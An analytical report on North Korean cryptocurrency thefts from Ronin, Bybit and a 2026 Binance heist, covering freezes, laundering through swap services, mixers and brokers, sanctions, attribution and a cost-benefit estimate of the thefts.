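Issuers can freeze some tokens, so thieves hurry to exchange them for ether or bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze. The Ronin thieves swapped their 25.5 million USDC for ether soon after the theft. According to Greig, the FBI saw the Binance thieves converting stolen assets mainly into ether. EconoTimes' *Elliptic Traces $175 Million in Binance Theft Into Bitcoin (BTC)* (2026) reported that by 7 November Elliptic had traced $175 million of the Binance money to about 2,300 bitcoin.

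### Three thefts compared

By the day after the Binance theft, the issuers had frozen about $2.4 billion, according to *It's always North Korea* (White 2026). In late November the frozen total was $2.85 billion, about 45% of the $6.34 billion that Binance says it lost. About 3% of the funds stolen from Bybit had been frozen by early March 2025, and Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, put the share at 3.84% on 21 April.

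| | Ronin, March 2022 | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when stolen | $540–568 million | $1.46 billion | $6.34 billion |
| Main assets | Ether | Ether | Bitcoin, ether, stablecoins and other tokens |
| Share moved | 18% laundered by 14 April 2022 | 83% swapped for bitcoin by 4 March 2025; all cashed out by September 2025, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | About 9% through one swap service, THORChain, by late November 2026 |
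| Share frozen, seized or returned | About 1% recovered from Binance accounts in April 2022; about 10% seized by September 2022 | About 3% frozen by early March 2025; 3.84% frozen by 21 April 2025 | 45% frozen by late November 2026; 19% seized or restrained by 12 November (part of the frozen money); 0.4% returned by 2 December |

The figures for how much of the stolen cryptocurrency was moved are only roughly comparable. The Ronin figure is Elliptic's estimate of what the thieves had laundered, whereas Zhou counted ether that had been converted to bitcoin, most of which investigators could still trace. The Binance figure leaves out money that took other routes.

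The difference in freezes probably comes mostly from what the thieves took. Bybit's wallet held ether and a few tokens that represent ether, so stablecoin issuers could freeze little of it. Binance's hot wallets held whatever its customers might withdraw, including large amounts of stablecoins. The quick response helped too, but responders could not freeze the bitcoin the thieves took that night.

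### Frozen, seized and returned

Freezing stolen tokens stops the thief from using them but doesn't return them to the victim. They usually stay at the thief's address until an issuer or a court decides what to do with them.

A seizure gives a government legal control of the money. On 12 November 2026 the FBI said it had seized more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money, according to *FBI says US has seized $1.2 bil. worth of cryptocurrency* (The Korea Times, 2026). *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports more precisely that the Justice Department had a court's permission to "seize or restrain" that amount. Restrained property stays where it is, under an order that nobody may move it. The $1.2 billion was part of the money that companies had already frozen, which officials put at $2.7 billion at the time, so it does not add to North Korea's total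 losses.

Binance got its first money back on 2 December. BitGo, which issues a stablecoin called USD1, moved 27,824,039 frozen tokens to an address that Binance uses for recovered assets, according to The Korea Daily. That is about 1% of the frozen money. A court in Abu Dhabi has also approved Binance's request for an injunction to freeze assets.

Recoveries from the Ronin theft took longer and were much smaller. In September 2022 Chainalysis announced that investigators had seized more than $30 million, the first seizure of cryptocurrency from North Korean hackers. Chainalysis estimated that this was about 10% of the amount stolen, after adjusting for the fall in prices. Norway's economic crime police seized about $5.9 million more in February 2023, eleven months after the theft. Because the ledger is permanent, launderers can still lose the money if they make a mistake a year later.

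The freeze matters most to North Korea because the country immediately loses the use of the money. It makes no difference to North Korea whether Binance or a government ends up with the tokens.

### Splitting the money and changing blockchains

The thieves still controlled about $3.5 billion from Binance that nobody had frozen. Within days they had made about 40,000 transactions to spread funds over about 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, using a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to Elliptic's figures in Greig.

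Investigators can follow all of this, but acting on it in time is difficult. An exchange might find nothing wrong with a wallet in the morning, and stolen money might arrive there that afternoon. Splitting the money also limits the damage from any one freeze. *North Korean Crypto-to-Fiat Activity* (Owen and També, 2026), a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the investigation company ZeroShadow found launderers had broken some of the Bybit money into pieces as small as $30,000. In pieces of that size, $1.46 billion would make nearly 49,000 transfers, and losing one would cost the launderers about 0.002% of the total.

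Launderers move money from one blockchain to another through services that don't require identification. ZeroShadow found that 95% of the money stolen from Bybit passed through decentralised services, which are run by programs or networks of computers rather than by a company that holds customer accounts. On THORChain, for example, a user can send ether and receive bitcoin, which the computers that run the network pay out from a shared pool.

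Chainalysis and Elliptic estimated that more than $600 million of the Binance money had passed through THORChain by late November, according to AsiaOne's *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* (2026), a reprinted Reuters article. Elliptic said the figure might count some money more than once. On 31 October the FBI called on the people running THORChain's computers to block the thieves' addresses. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs called it "pretty extraordinary" for the FBI to single out a service like that. According to its website, THORChain does not censor transactions or check customers' identities.

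TRM estimates that THORChain earned up to $1 million in fees from these swaps. That is less than 0.2% of the $600 million, so this stage of laundering is very cheap.

Few services can handle hundreds of millions of dollars. Chad Barraford, a co-founder of THORChain, said that criminals would go elsewhere if it closed, which may be true for small sums, but a larger theft can fail for lack of such a service. In March 2024 a North Korean developer working undercover at Munchables, a blockchain game, stole about 17,400 ether, then worth $62.5 million. The game ran on a small blockchain called Blast. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team reports that Blast's own bridge made users wait 14 days to withdraw, while the faster bridges limited transfers to 3 ether each. Moving all the ether through the faster bridges would have taken about 5,800 transfers. The thieves cashed out only $6,220, and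 they returned the funds the next day after talking to Blast's creator.

The Munchables thieves were probably undercover IT workers with little experience of laundering, whereas TraderTraitor plans its laundering in advance. Still, the case shows that limits on bridges can work even when nobody can freeze the coins.

### Mixers

Splitting stolen cryptocurrency and moving it between blockchains makes the trail longer, but a patient investigator can still follow it. Mixers are meant to break the trail by pooling funds from many users.

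A coinjoin mixes bitcoin by combining several people's payments in a single transaction, so that an observer can't match the coins going in with those coming out. Elliptic found that at least 2,310 bitcoin from Binance, worth $149 million, had gone through coinjoins since 1 November, about 90% of it in the latest four days, according to CoinLab's *Binance hackers mix 2,310 BTC ($149M) through coinjoins* (2026). By late November the total was $342 million. AsiaOne reports that a person known only as Kruw coordinates most of the service.

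How well a mixer hides stolen coins depends on how many of the coins in it come from other people. Suppose 100 people each put in one bitcoin and each take one out at a new address. If one of them is a thief, any coin that comes out has a 1% chance of being the stolen one. If the thief supplied 80 of the 100 coins, 80% of those coming out are stolen, and an exchange would have good reason to refuse them all. A thief with $1 billion therefore needs a very large mixer or a lot of time.

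Launderers also disguise transfers of stolen money as ordinary trades. Elliptic saw them create worthless tokens and trade them through shared pools on decentralised exchanges, so that the wallets holding stolen money never paid the receiving wallets directly. According to Greig, they had tried something similar with the Bybit money. Investigators can still spot the pattern, because few other people have a reason to trade a worthless token for millions of dollars.

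### The sanctions on Tornado Cash and their reversal

By mid-April 2022, Elliptic had traced about $80 million from the Ronin theft into Tornado Cash, a mixer that runs as a set of contracts on Ethereum. That was most of the laundering it had traced from the theft so far. A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed amount of ether and later withdraws the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that he made one of the deposits without revealing which one.

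The US Treasury responded by sanctioning mixers. In May 2022 it sanctioned Blender, which it said had handled more than $20.5 million stolen from Ronin. In August it sanctioned Tornado Cash, saying that users had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, including more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus Group. Americans could then no longer legally use Tornado Cash without the Treasury's permission.

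Blender's operators could shut it down, but nobody could shut down the main Tornado Cash contracts, because the developers had given up the power to change them. The sanctions could only deter people from using Tornado Cash. This helped somewhat, because a mixer with fewer honest users hides stolen money less well, but North Korean launderers could switch to other mixers, such as Sinbad, which the Treasury sanctioned in November 2023.

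Six Tornado Cash users challenged the sanctions in court. The Treasury had imposed them under a 1977 law that lets it block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the mixer's unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody owned them or could stop others from using them. The court did not find the mixer harmless, and it suggested that Congress could update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, a month after the Bybit theft.

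Tornado Cash never stopped working, and the Binance hackers used it in October 2026 to fund the start of their operation. The United States had lifted its sanctions on Tornado Cash by then, but that probably mattered little to the hackers, who had never had any reason to obey them.

### Selling to brokers

North Korea still has to convert mixed bitcoin into money it can spend. Elliptic says the launderers of the Binance money will need services such as over-the-counter brokers, who buy cryptocurrency directly from the seller instead of matching buyers and sellers on an exchange. According to Kim (2025), in *New Report Reveals the Alarming Reach of North Korea’s Crypto Hackers*, the monitoring team describes a nine-step laundering process that ends with such brokers, and found that brokers in China, Russia and Cambodia had helped. DL News reports that Russian brokers cashed out at least $60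 million and that a partner in Hong Kong helped convert more than $100 million linked to Bybit.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team also found that North Korea had used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder money from thefts or IT work. Brokers often pay into accounts that North Koreans control, using bank cards on China's UnionPay network. Other brokers keep cash in many currencies at their offices, so a courier can collect payment without a bank recording it, according to Owen and També.

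One important outlet was Huione Pay, a Cambodian payments company with branches where customers could exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. In July 2024 the stablecoin issuer Tether froze tokens in a Huione wallet after about $35 million linked to the DMM Bitcoin theft reached it. The US Treasury's financial crimes agency moved to cut the wider Huione group off from American banks in May 2025, and in December Cambodia's central bank announced the liquidation of Huione Pay. Launderers had other options by then. Elliptic traced some of the money stolen from WazirX to private deals on two Chinese-language marketplaces, one owned by Huione and a separate one called Xinbi. Both marketplaces held the cryptocurrency until buyer and seller had kept their bargain. Nobody outside the deals knows their terms, though Elliptic thinks the sellers may have received cash.

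Some of the stolen cryptocurrency is never converted to cash. The monitoring team found that North Korean officials have used stablecoins in deals for military equipment and for raw materials such as copper. In a case from before the big thefts, US prosecutors alleged that people laundering money for North Korea had used front companies to pay for tobacco products and communications equipment.

Launderers thus get rid of stablecoins at the beginning and may return to them at the end. The issuer can still freeze them then, but only if it can tell that the money was stolen. An employee of one cryptocurrency company told Owen and També that North Koreans sell $7,000 at a time to individual buyers, and such sales will be hard to notice.

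### Who bears the risk of a freeze

Michael Barnhart of DTEX thinks TraderTraitor hands stolen money to Chinese launderers almost immediately. He told Greig that the launderers pay a lump sum or a percentage, and that the risk of freezes and tracking then "falls entirely on the Chinese criminal syndicates". He said other North Korean groups, such as CryptoCore, hand over their money more slowly.

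There is good evidence that Chinese launderers play a large part. ZeroShadow told Owen and També that Chinese organised crime groups laundered the Bybit money for TraderTraitor and gave it cash in return. ZeroShadow also found that the devices used to reach cryptocurrency services change when outside groups take over the laundering. The private investigator ZachXBT spent months posing as a customer of a Chinese network, which he says laundered more than $1 billion for Lazarus Group, including much of the Bybit money. *A Chinese Network Laundered More Than $1 Billion* (Daodu, 2026) reports that one of the network's wallets received transaction fees from addresses linked to the Bybit theft. The operators' private messages also matched transfers on the public ledger.

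There is weaker evidence that the handover is immediate. Pierce Vaughn, an investigator at Chainalysis, described the automated system moving the Binance money as TraderTraitor's own, and in mid-November the Justice Department said TraderTraitor was still laundering it. Both may have been using the name loosely for whoever held the coins. Elliptic, which looks for changes in behaviour on the ledger, believes that ownership often changes on the Bitcoin blockchain. If so, North Korea often keeps stolen ether at least until somebody has swapped it for bitcoin. According to EconoTimes, the stolen bitcoin and the thieves' main holdings of ether had not moved as of 7 November. A buyer could have left them there, but someone who had paid for more than $1 billion of traceable bitcoin would probably want to start selling.

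Investigators usually infer a handover from signs such as stolen coins mixing with the proceeds of online scams. But private keys can change hands without leaving any record on the ledger, so Barnhart may be right about an early sale even if investigators see no sign of it.

The terms of the sale affect who loses money when an issuer freezes the coins. If the launderers pay North Korea a lump sum in advance, they bear the loss. If they pay a percentage of what they manage to cash out, North Korea shares it. Barnhart mentions both arrangements, so the launderers don't always bear all the risk. Even with a lump sum, they would presumably offer less when they expected more freezes. North Korea also bears any loss that happens before the sale. Issuers froze about $2.4 billion of the Binance money within a day, and North Korea bore that loss unless TraderTraitor had already sold it.

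The launderers fight to keep the coins, no matter who owns them by then. An employee of another cryptocurrency company told Owen and També that when the company held up a suspicious payment, the customer used to ask for a refund once and then give up. Now such a customer might send 50 to 70 complaints, sometimes cursing in Chinese.

### The discount and what reaches the state

Owen and També say buyers sometimes get stolen coins at a discount, but they give no figure. The best clue to its size is Daodu's report that in March 2025 ZachXBT gave the Chinese network 349,700 USDC to move and accepted a 5% loss on each transaction. North Korea's terms could be quite different. It brings far more business, which might earn it a better price, but its coins are among the most closely watched in the world. ZachXBT was also trying to win the operators' trust, so he may not have bargained hard.

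The Binance theft would be profitable even if launderers took a large cut. If they kept 5% of the $3.5 billion that nobody froze, North Korea would receive about $3.3 billion, and if they kept half, it would receive about $1.7 billion, more than the total stolen from Bybit.

The monitoring team says that all the money stolen from Bybit had become ordinary currency by September 2025, and a US government editorial published by VOA repeats this. "All" must be an exaggeration, since Zhou had reported in April that almost 4% was frozen. Some of the converted money also doesn't reach Pyongyang, because brokers and couriers keep a share and North Korea may spend some of it abroad. Kim reports the monitoring team's finding that stolen cryptocurrency supplied about a third of the country's foreign revenue. That share would be too high if the team counted coins at their value when stolen.

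Thieves can also lose money while they wait, because the price of the stolen coins can fall. Redbord told Reuters that laundering the Binance money could take months or years. The thieves' 18,270 bitcoin were worth about $1.4 billion on the night of the theft, or $76,600 each. CoinLab's figures for the coinjoins imply a price of about $64,500 a few weeks later, which would have reduced the value of those coins by about $220 million. That is nearly eight times as much as Binance had recovered by 2 December.

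## The penalties North Korea has faced for these thefts

The United States has charged three North Korean programmers, sanctioned the groups they work for, and publicly blamed North Korea for each of the four big heists. Other governments have added joint statements and short sanctions lists of their own. Apart from the freezes on stolen cryptocurrency, most of the direct harm has fallen on launderers, brokers and other helpers outside North Korea.

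### From 31 months to two days

| Theft | Formal US attribution | Time from theft | What officials published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Bank, 4 February 2016 | 6 September 2018 | 31 months | A detailed sworn statement by an FBI agent |
| Ronin, 23 March 2022 | 14 April 2022 | 22 days | One Ethereum address |
| Bybit, 21 February 2025 | 26 February 2025 | 5 days | About fifty addresses |
| Binance, 29 October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | 2 days | More than 600 addresses |

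If the clock starts when each victim disclosed its loss, Ronin took 16 days and Bangladesh Bank 30 months.

Cryptocurrency explains much of the change. In the Bangladesh Bank case, investigators depended on search warrants and help from foreign governments. Within hours of a cryptocurrency theft, they can start comparing the thieves' wallet addresses with those from earlier cases.

US officials also now have a reason to act quickly. The Bangladesh complaint had to support a criminal charge, which could wait. After the Binance theft, the FBI and two other agencies asked exchanges, blockchain operators and tracing companies to block the hackers' addresses, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says US will talk to N. Korea if it is behind* (2026). These requests become less useful as the hackers move the money. The public gets less evidence when officials act this quickly. The Russian newspaper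 Kommersant (2026) pointed out that the FBI had listed more than 600 wallets without offering proof of North Korea's guilt.

The trend was less steady than the four heists suggest. Hackers robbed the Japanese exchange DMM Bitcoin on 31 May 2024, and the FBI and Japan's police did not name TraderTraitor until 23 December, almost seven months later. The US government took about six months to blame North Korea publicly for the WazirX theft of July 2024. Both delays were much longer than the one after the earlier, larger Ronin theft.

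### Charges against people out of reach

US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok in 2018 and, in 2021, accused him and two other programmers of a conspiracy to steal and extort more than $1.3 billion in money and cryptocurrency. None of them is known to be in custody. North Korea does not hand over its intelligence staff, so the charges mainly limit where the men can travel. That could matter to North Korea, which prosecutors said had at times stationed the hackers in China and Russia, though neither country is likely to send them to the United States.

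The only person who went to prison in connection with that case was a helper, Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who organised people to withdraw stolen cash from ATMs and launder the proceeds of bank hacks, including some by North Korea. He pleaded guilty, and in September 2021 a US judge sentenced him to 11 years and 8 months and ordered him to pay more than $30 million in restitution.

North Koreans working abroad can also face US prosecution if their host country cooperates with Washington. In March 2021 Malaysia extradited Mun Chol Myong, a North Korean businessman, to the United States to face charges of laundering money to buy luxury goods. He wasn't accused of hacking. North Korea responded by breaking off diplomatic relations with Malaysia, so it lost its embassy there as well as a business agent.

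### Sanctions on hackers, wallets and helpers

When the Treasury puts someone on its main sanctions list, Americans must freeze any of that person's property they hold and stop doing business with him. This does little to a hacking group that has no American bank account and never used its own name with an exchange. So when the Treasury listed Lazarus Group and its subgroups in 2019, the listing mattered mainly as a warning to anyone who might deal with them.

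Listing a wallet is more practical, because exchanges can automatically refuse money from it. But the thieves can create new wallets much faster than officials can list them. The Treasury listed eight Ethereum addresses for the Ronin theft over about three weeks, while the people laundering the Binance money used a new wallet every 25 seconds. The FBI's notices, which don't require a sanctions listing, have covered many more addresses.

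Helpers have more to lose, since they often want to keep using banks and exchanges under their own names. The Treasury sanctioned two Chinese launderers in March 2020. In April 2023 it sanctioned Wu Huihui, a trader in China who had converted stolen cryptocurrency for Lazarus Group; Cheng Hung Man, a trader in Hong Kong who worked with him; and Sim Hyon Sop, a North Korean bank representative who received some of the country's cryptocurrency earnings. The sanctions on mixers and the American action against the Cambodian group Huione also targeted businesses that served other customers besides North Korea.

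The latest sanctions came on 28 October 2026, the day before the Binance theft. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* names ten people and one entity for their involvement with North Korea's undercover IT workers, not for the heists. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Treasury accuses two Russians on the list, Vitold Obertas and Ilya Boykov, of handling about $3.5 million each for a North Korean shell company. The United States had already sanctioned that company in March. Another man on the list, Kim Ki Hyok, led a group of IT workers in Russia, made sure they met their earnings targets and sent at least $500,000 home. The Binance thieves took about 900 times as much as the two Russians allegedly laundered together.

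Other governments have mostly followed the American lists. In July 2020 the European Union sanctioned Chosun Expo, the front company that employed Park, for supporting several attacks, including the Bangladesh Bank theft. South Korea imposed its first sanctions over North Korean hacking in February 2023, on four people, including Park, and seven organisations, including Lazarus Group and Chosun Expo. These measures probably had little effect on the hackers, because they had few assets in either place and were unlikely to visit.

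### Joint statements

In January 2025 the United States, Japan and South Korea issued a joint statement blaming North Korea for the thefts from DMM Bitcoin, WazirX and Radiant Capital, among others, and warning the cryptocurrency industry about North Korean hackers and undercover IT workers. A joint statement makes it harder for North Korea to dismiss an accusation as purely American, and it may prompt companies to check their staff and suppliers. But it doesn't take any money from North Korea, and it didn't prevent the theft from Bybit five weeks later, in February, which was larger than all the thefts named in the statement combined.

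### Action against the hackers' own systems

US authorities have sometimes targeted the hackers' equipment. On 12 November 2026, the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized cloud infrastructure that North Korean hackers used for FaceStealer, a scheme that had brought in more than $400 million in 18 months.

According to Greig, the hackers took over a victim's account on a service such as Telegram or LinkedIn and invited the victim's contacts to a video meeting. The invitation led to a fake website, where the hackers played recordings of earlier victims so that the meeting seemed to have many participants. They then claimed there was a technical problem, for example that nobody could hear the target, and offered a "fix" that installed malware. Meanwhile, they recorded the target's webcam to use on the next person. The FBI got a warrant to seize more than 900 of these recordings.

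This is one of the few penalties that directly affected the hackers. They lost servers and videos, and unless they kept copies elsewhere, they can replace the videos only by deceiving more people. An FBI agent told Greig it was unclear whether the hackers had used FaceStealer against Binance.

Cyberattacks on North Korea itself are harder to document, and the reported ones had other motives than punishing these heists:

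- In December 2014, North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours, soon after President Obama promised a response to the Sony Pictures attack. The United States did not accept responsibility.
- In 2017 the Washington Post reported that US Cyber Command had flooded the servers of RGB hackers with traffic to cut off their internet access. This was part of a wider campaign of pressure on North Korea, and the effects were temporary.
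- In January 2022 Alejandro Caceres, an American security researcher, repeatedly knocked North Korean websites offline by himself. North Korean hackers had targeted him a year earlier, and he was frustrated that the US government had done nothing visible about it.

Ordinary North Koreans have almost no internet access, so such outages mainly affect officials, state companies and perhaps the hackers. Those who work from China or Russia would barely notice them.

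### How Russia's veto ended the UN panel

The UN Security Council imposed the most damaging sanctions on North Korea but has not added to them since 2017. A new resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members, including Russia and China, can veto it.

In May 2022, two months after the Ronin theft, the United States proposed a Security Council resolution in response to North Korean missile tests. It would have cut the country's permitted oil imports and put Lazarus Group on the UN sanctions list. Thirteen members voted for it, but Russia and China vetoed it, arguing that more sanctions would not bring North Korea back to talks.

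The Council then lost its Panel of Experts, which it had created in 2009 to investigate breaches of the sanctions. The panel regularly published detailed reports, some of which covered hacking. In its last full report, in March 2024, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. On 28 March Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, while China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour. The mandate expired on 30 April.

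Russia said the sanctions had become outdated and wanted the Council to review them every year or set an end date. The United States and its allies said Russia was reacting to the panel's new investigation of reports that it was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Both explanations may be true. A panel that documented those purchases would have embarrassed Russia, which had voted to ban them.

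The UN sanctions stayed in force because they have no end date. Russia and China can veto new ones, and the United States, Britain and France can veto the removal of existing ones, so the rules have changed little since 2017, before the biggest cryptocurrency heists.

In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to take over part of the panel's work. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and New Zealand. The team can publish what its members know, and its 2025 report on hacking was far more detailed about individual groups and launderers than most government statements. But it lacks the Council's authority, so it cannot add anyone to the UN list, and countries outside the group have no duty to answer its questions. Russia and China can also dismiss it as a club of American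 allies more easily than they could dismiss a panel that included their own nationals.

### What Russia and China provide

Russia and China help North Korea with more than their votes. North Korean IT workers live in both countries, and brokers in both have turned stolen cryptocurrency into money. American police cannot arrest any of these people without the host government's help. The monitoring team's members gave China some of their names in 2024, but the team still reported extensive networks there a year later.

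Russia's support also makes new economic penalties less of a threat to North Korea, which can now better withstand losing customers elsewhere. Russia has bought North Korean shells and missiles since 2023, and in June 2024 the two countries signed a treaty that commits each to help the other if it is attacked. The monitoring team reported that Russia supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of refined oil in 2024, over twice what the UN allows it to import in a year.

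China's position is more mixed. It voted for the 2017 sanctions, and as by far North Korea's largest trading partner, it could hurt the country badly. It also has reasons not to, because a collapse on its border could bring refugees and American troops closer. After the Binance theft, *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, consisted mostly of North Korea's denial and described the hackers as "allegedly" supported by the state.

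### The response to the Binance theft

On 30 October 2026, the day after the theft, the American, Japanese and South Korean foreign ministers met in the US state of Georgia. They agreed to cooperate more closely against North Korean hacking, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026). The FBI made its accusation the next day.

President Trump undercut the FBI's announcement the same day, saying "We don't know if it's North Korea" and that if it was, "we'll talk to North Korea about it." He also said he was not concerned. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said Trump remained open to talks with Kim Jong Un, though no meeting was scheduled. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026), some observers thought Trump was keeping his options open for a summit. If so, he had a reason to avoid punishing North Korea that was unrelated to the evidence.

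In her statement denying the theft, Kim Yo Jong said that because of American hostility, "We have issues to reconsider in diverse aspects." She did not say which issues, but she seemed to be hinting that North Korea might refuse talks with Washington if the United States pressed the accusation. The Associated Press reported that North Korea had stepped up its weapons tests before the theft, probably to gain leverage in such talks.

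The State Department was firmer than the president. On 7 November a spokesperson called on governments to enforce the existing sanctions and called "coordinated unilateral sanctions" a strong tool, according to The Korea Times' *US calls for coordinated action against N. Korean cyber threats* (2026). Several countries impose such sanctions separately but at the same time, without going through the Security Council. The department would not say whether it had discussed new sanctions with South Korea or shared its findings about the theft.

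South Korea's position was unclear. On 5 November an official at the unification ministry, which handles relations with the North, said Seoul had not started discussing sanctions because the facts of the theft were not fully established. The foreign ministry said it was reviewing possible measures, including sanctions over hacking, but had not decided. According to Segye Ilbo, Seoul wants to support American pressure on the North but might end up at odds with Washington if Trump and Kim start talking. South Korea also has very little left to withdraw, since it closed its last large joint business with the North, the Kaesong industrial park, in 2016.

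The G7 foreign ministers promised on 10 November to cooperate over North Korea's cyberattacks (*G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks*, 2026). A day later, The Korea Herald quoted a South Korean diplomat who wanted an overhaul of cybersecurity (*Senior Seoul diplomat says crypto heists carry 'significant' intl. security implications*, 2026).

American prosecutors got a court's permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the Binance money, then began an action on 23 November to forfeit more than $1.1 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). If a court orders forfeiture, the government will own the money and can return it to the victim. Prosecutors began this action less than four weeks after the theft, whereas the first announced seizure of the Ronin money came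 more than five months after that theft.

The original freeze had already deprived North Korea or its launderers of the funds, so forfeiture adds no further loss. The diplomatic measures announced in the first month included no new sanction on North Korea for the theft.

### How much North Korea has stolen

Chainalysis and TRM Labs both publish estimates of North Korea's cryptocurrency thefts. They agree that 2026 was the worst year, but their estimates for earlier years differ a good deal.

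| Year | Chainalysis | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.7 billion | About $850 million |
| 2023 | $1.0 billion, later reduced to $661 million | At least $600 million |
| 2024 | $1.34 billion | About $800 million |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | $1.6 billion in the first half |
| 2026 | Roughly $7 billion, implied by its total for 2021–2026 | $7.4 billion by 30 October |

The companies published these estimates at different times, so the sum of a column will not exactly match their current totals. Chainalysis puts losses from 2021 through 2026 at more than $13 billion. TRM counts $12.8 billion over a longer period, starting in 2017.

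The gap probably exists mainly because Chainalysis and TRM attribute different thefts to North Korea. Chainalysis counted 20 North Korean thefts in 2023 and 47 in 2024, while TRM counts 100 since 2017. Many small thefts leave too little evidence for a confident attribution, and a company that accepts weaker evidence will report a higher total. Analysts also change their minds, as Chainalysis did about 2023. The value of a theft also depends on the price used for the stolen coins, but this matters less if both companies use the price on the day of the theft.

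Five thefts account for most of the total. According to TRM Labs, Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin together lost $9.1 billion. The other 95 thefts averaged about $39 million each. TRM also says North Korea stole 85% of the value taken in all cryptocurrency hacks in 2026, up from 7% in 2020. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 share would be about 44%.

North Korea stole about $1 billion in the first ten months of 2026, not counting the Binance theft. The FBI blames TraderTraitor for taking nearly $300 million in April from KelpDAO, a service that issues tradable tokens against ether that its users deposit. On 24 September, Bitget's security systems detected unauthorised transfers from its hot wallets. *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget* (Reddy, 2026) reports an initial loss estimate of $351.6 million, then the largest crypto theft of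 the year. Bitget later raised the figure to more than $387 million, and its chief executive said North Korea was probably responsible. Five weeks after the Bitget theft, Binance lost about 16 times as much in another hot-wallet theft.

North Korea kept stealing after it was identified and punished, but without the penalties it might have stolen even more, or kept a larger share of what it took. Both companies' estimates of how much it stole fell in 2023, the year after the Treasury sanctioned Blender and Tornado Cash. This does not prove that the sanctions worked, because thefts by all cryptocurrency hackers fell sharply that year, including those by criminals who had nothing to do with North Korea.

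## Whether being identified is close to costless

North Korea's hackers have kept stealing even though US authorities now name the country within days. One explanation is that North Korea is already under nearly every available sanction, so being publicly identified does it almost no further harm.

The claim that North Korea loses little by being identified could mean that other governments have imposed few new penalties for the thefts, which is largely true. It could also mean that they have no penalties left to impose, which is harder to defend because North Korea still depends on trade with China, weapons sales to Russia and brokers in both countries.

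### Little left to lose

According to a Wilson Center policy paper, legal exports to China sustained North Korea in the early 2010s. The paper argues that the country could then shift to cyber theft because existing sanctions could not keep up with hacking or punish it.

Stephan Haggard and Marcus Noland's 2017 book *Hard Target* explains why sanctions have so little effect on governments like North Korea's. An authoritarian state can shift the hardship onto its citizens, so sanctions that hurt the country may barely affect the people who make the decisions.

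The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat deters only if the target believes it will be spared when it holds back. The UN sanctioned North Korea for its nuclear and missile programmes, so the country has little reason to expect relief if its hackers stop. Concern for its reputation may not restrain it much either, because TRM Labs already attributes 100 cryptocurrency thefts to North Korea and other governments would learn little from one more accusation.

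These arguments explain why another export ban would achieve little, but they leave open whether other measures would work. A country with very few trading partners would be badly hurt by losing any one of them. The thefts have also given North Korea something new to lose, since stolen cryptocurrency goes to the state itself and supplies a large part of its foreign income. Its leaders could not easily pass the loss of that income on to farmers and factory workers.

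### What a theft earns

A short formula separates the costs that a thief faces:

G = V(1 − f)(1 − c) − O − P

- G is North Korea's gain from the theft.
- V is the value its hackers take.
- f is the share that companies or governments freeze.
- c is the share of the rest that launderers keep.
- O is the cost of the operation, including methods the hackers can't use again.
- P is the added penalty, meaning the punishment North Korea suffers because somebody identified it, beyond what it already suffered.

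V and f are fairly well known. For Bybit, V is $1.46 billion and f is 3.84%. For Binance, V is $6.34 billion and f is about 46%, because the Justice Department said on 23 November 2026 that more than $2.9 billion had been frozen, seized or returned.

The launderers' share is much less certain. The lowest figure is the 5% loss that the private investigator ZachXBT accepted when he posed as a customer of a Chinese laundering network in 2025. The highest comes from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which estimated in February 2022 that North Korea got only a third of the stolen currency's value in some transactions. That would put c at two thirds. In RUSI's *Crypto crash threatens North Korea's stolen funds* (2022), the researcher Aaron Arnold compares selling stolen cryptocurrency to selling a stolen Van Gogh, which never fetches its market price.

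The security researcher Tay Monahan gave a figure between these. According to CryptoSlate's *North Korea’s hackers could have laundered as much as $1.5 billion*, she suggested that North Korea might have lost a total of 15% to freezes, fees and brokers on a group of thefts that included Bybit. With 3.84% frozen, a total loss of 15% implies that launderers and fees took about 12% of the rest. Monahan assumed the 15% for the sake of argument and called it optimistic.

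Nobody outside North Korea knows O. If 100 people worked on a theft for a year at $100,000 each, they would cost $10 million. Exposure of their methods could cost far more if it delayed the next thefts. Excluding Binance, North Korea stole about $100 million a month in the first ten months of 2026, so a three-month delay would cost it about $300 million. That is probably too high, since launderers would also have taken a share of that money. The last row of the table uses $10 million and $300 million as the limits for O.

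| | Bybit | Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Value taken | $1.46 billion | $6.34 billion |
| Left after freezes | $1.40 billion | $3.44 billion |
| North Korea's share if launderers keep 5% | $1.33 billion | $3.27 billion |
| North Korea's share if launderers keep 12% | $1.24 billion | $3.03 billion |
| North Korea's share if launderers keep two thirds | $0.47 billion | $1.15 billion |
| Added penalty that would cancel the gain | $0.17–1.32 billion | $0.85–3.26 billion |

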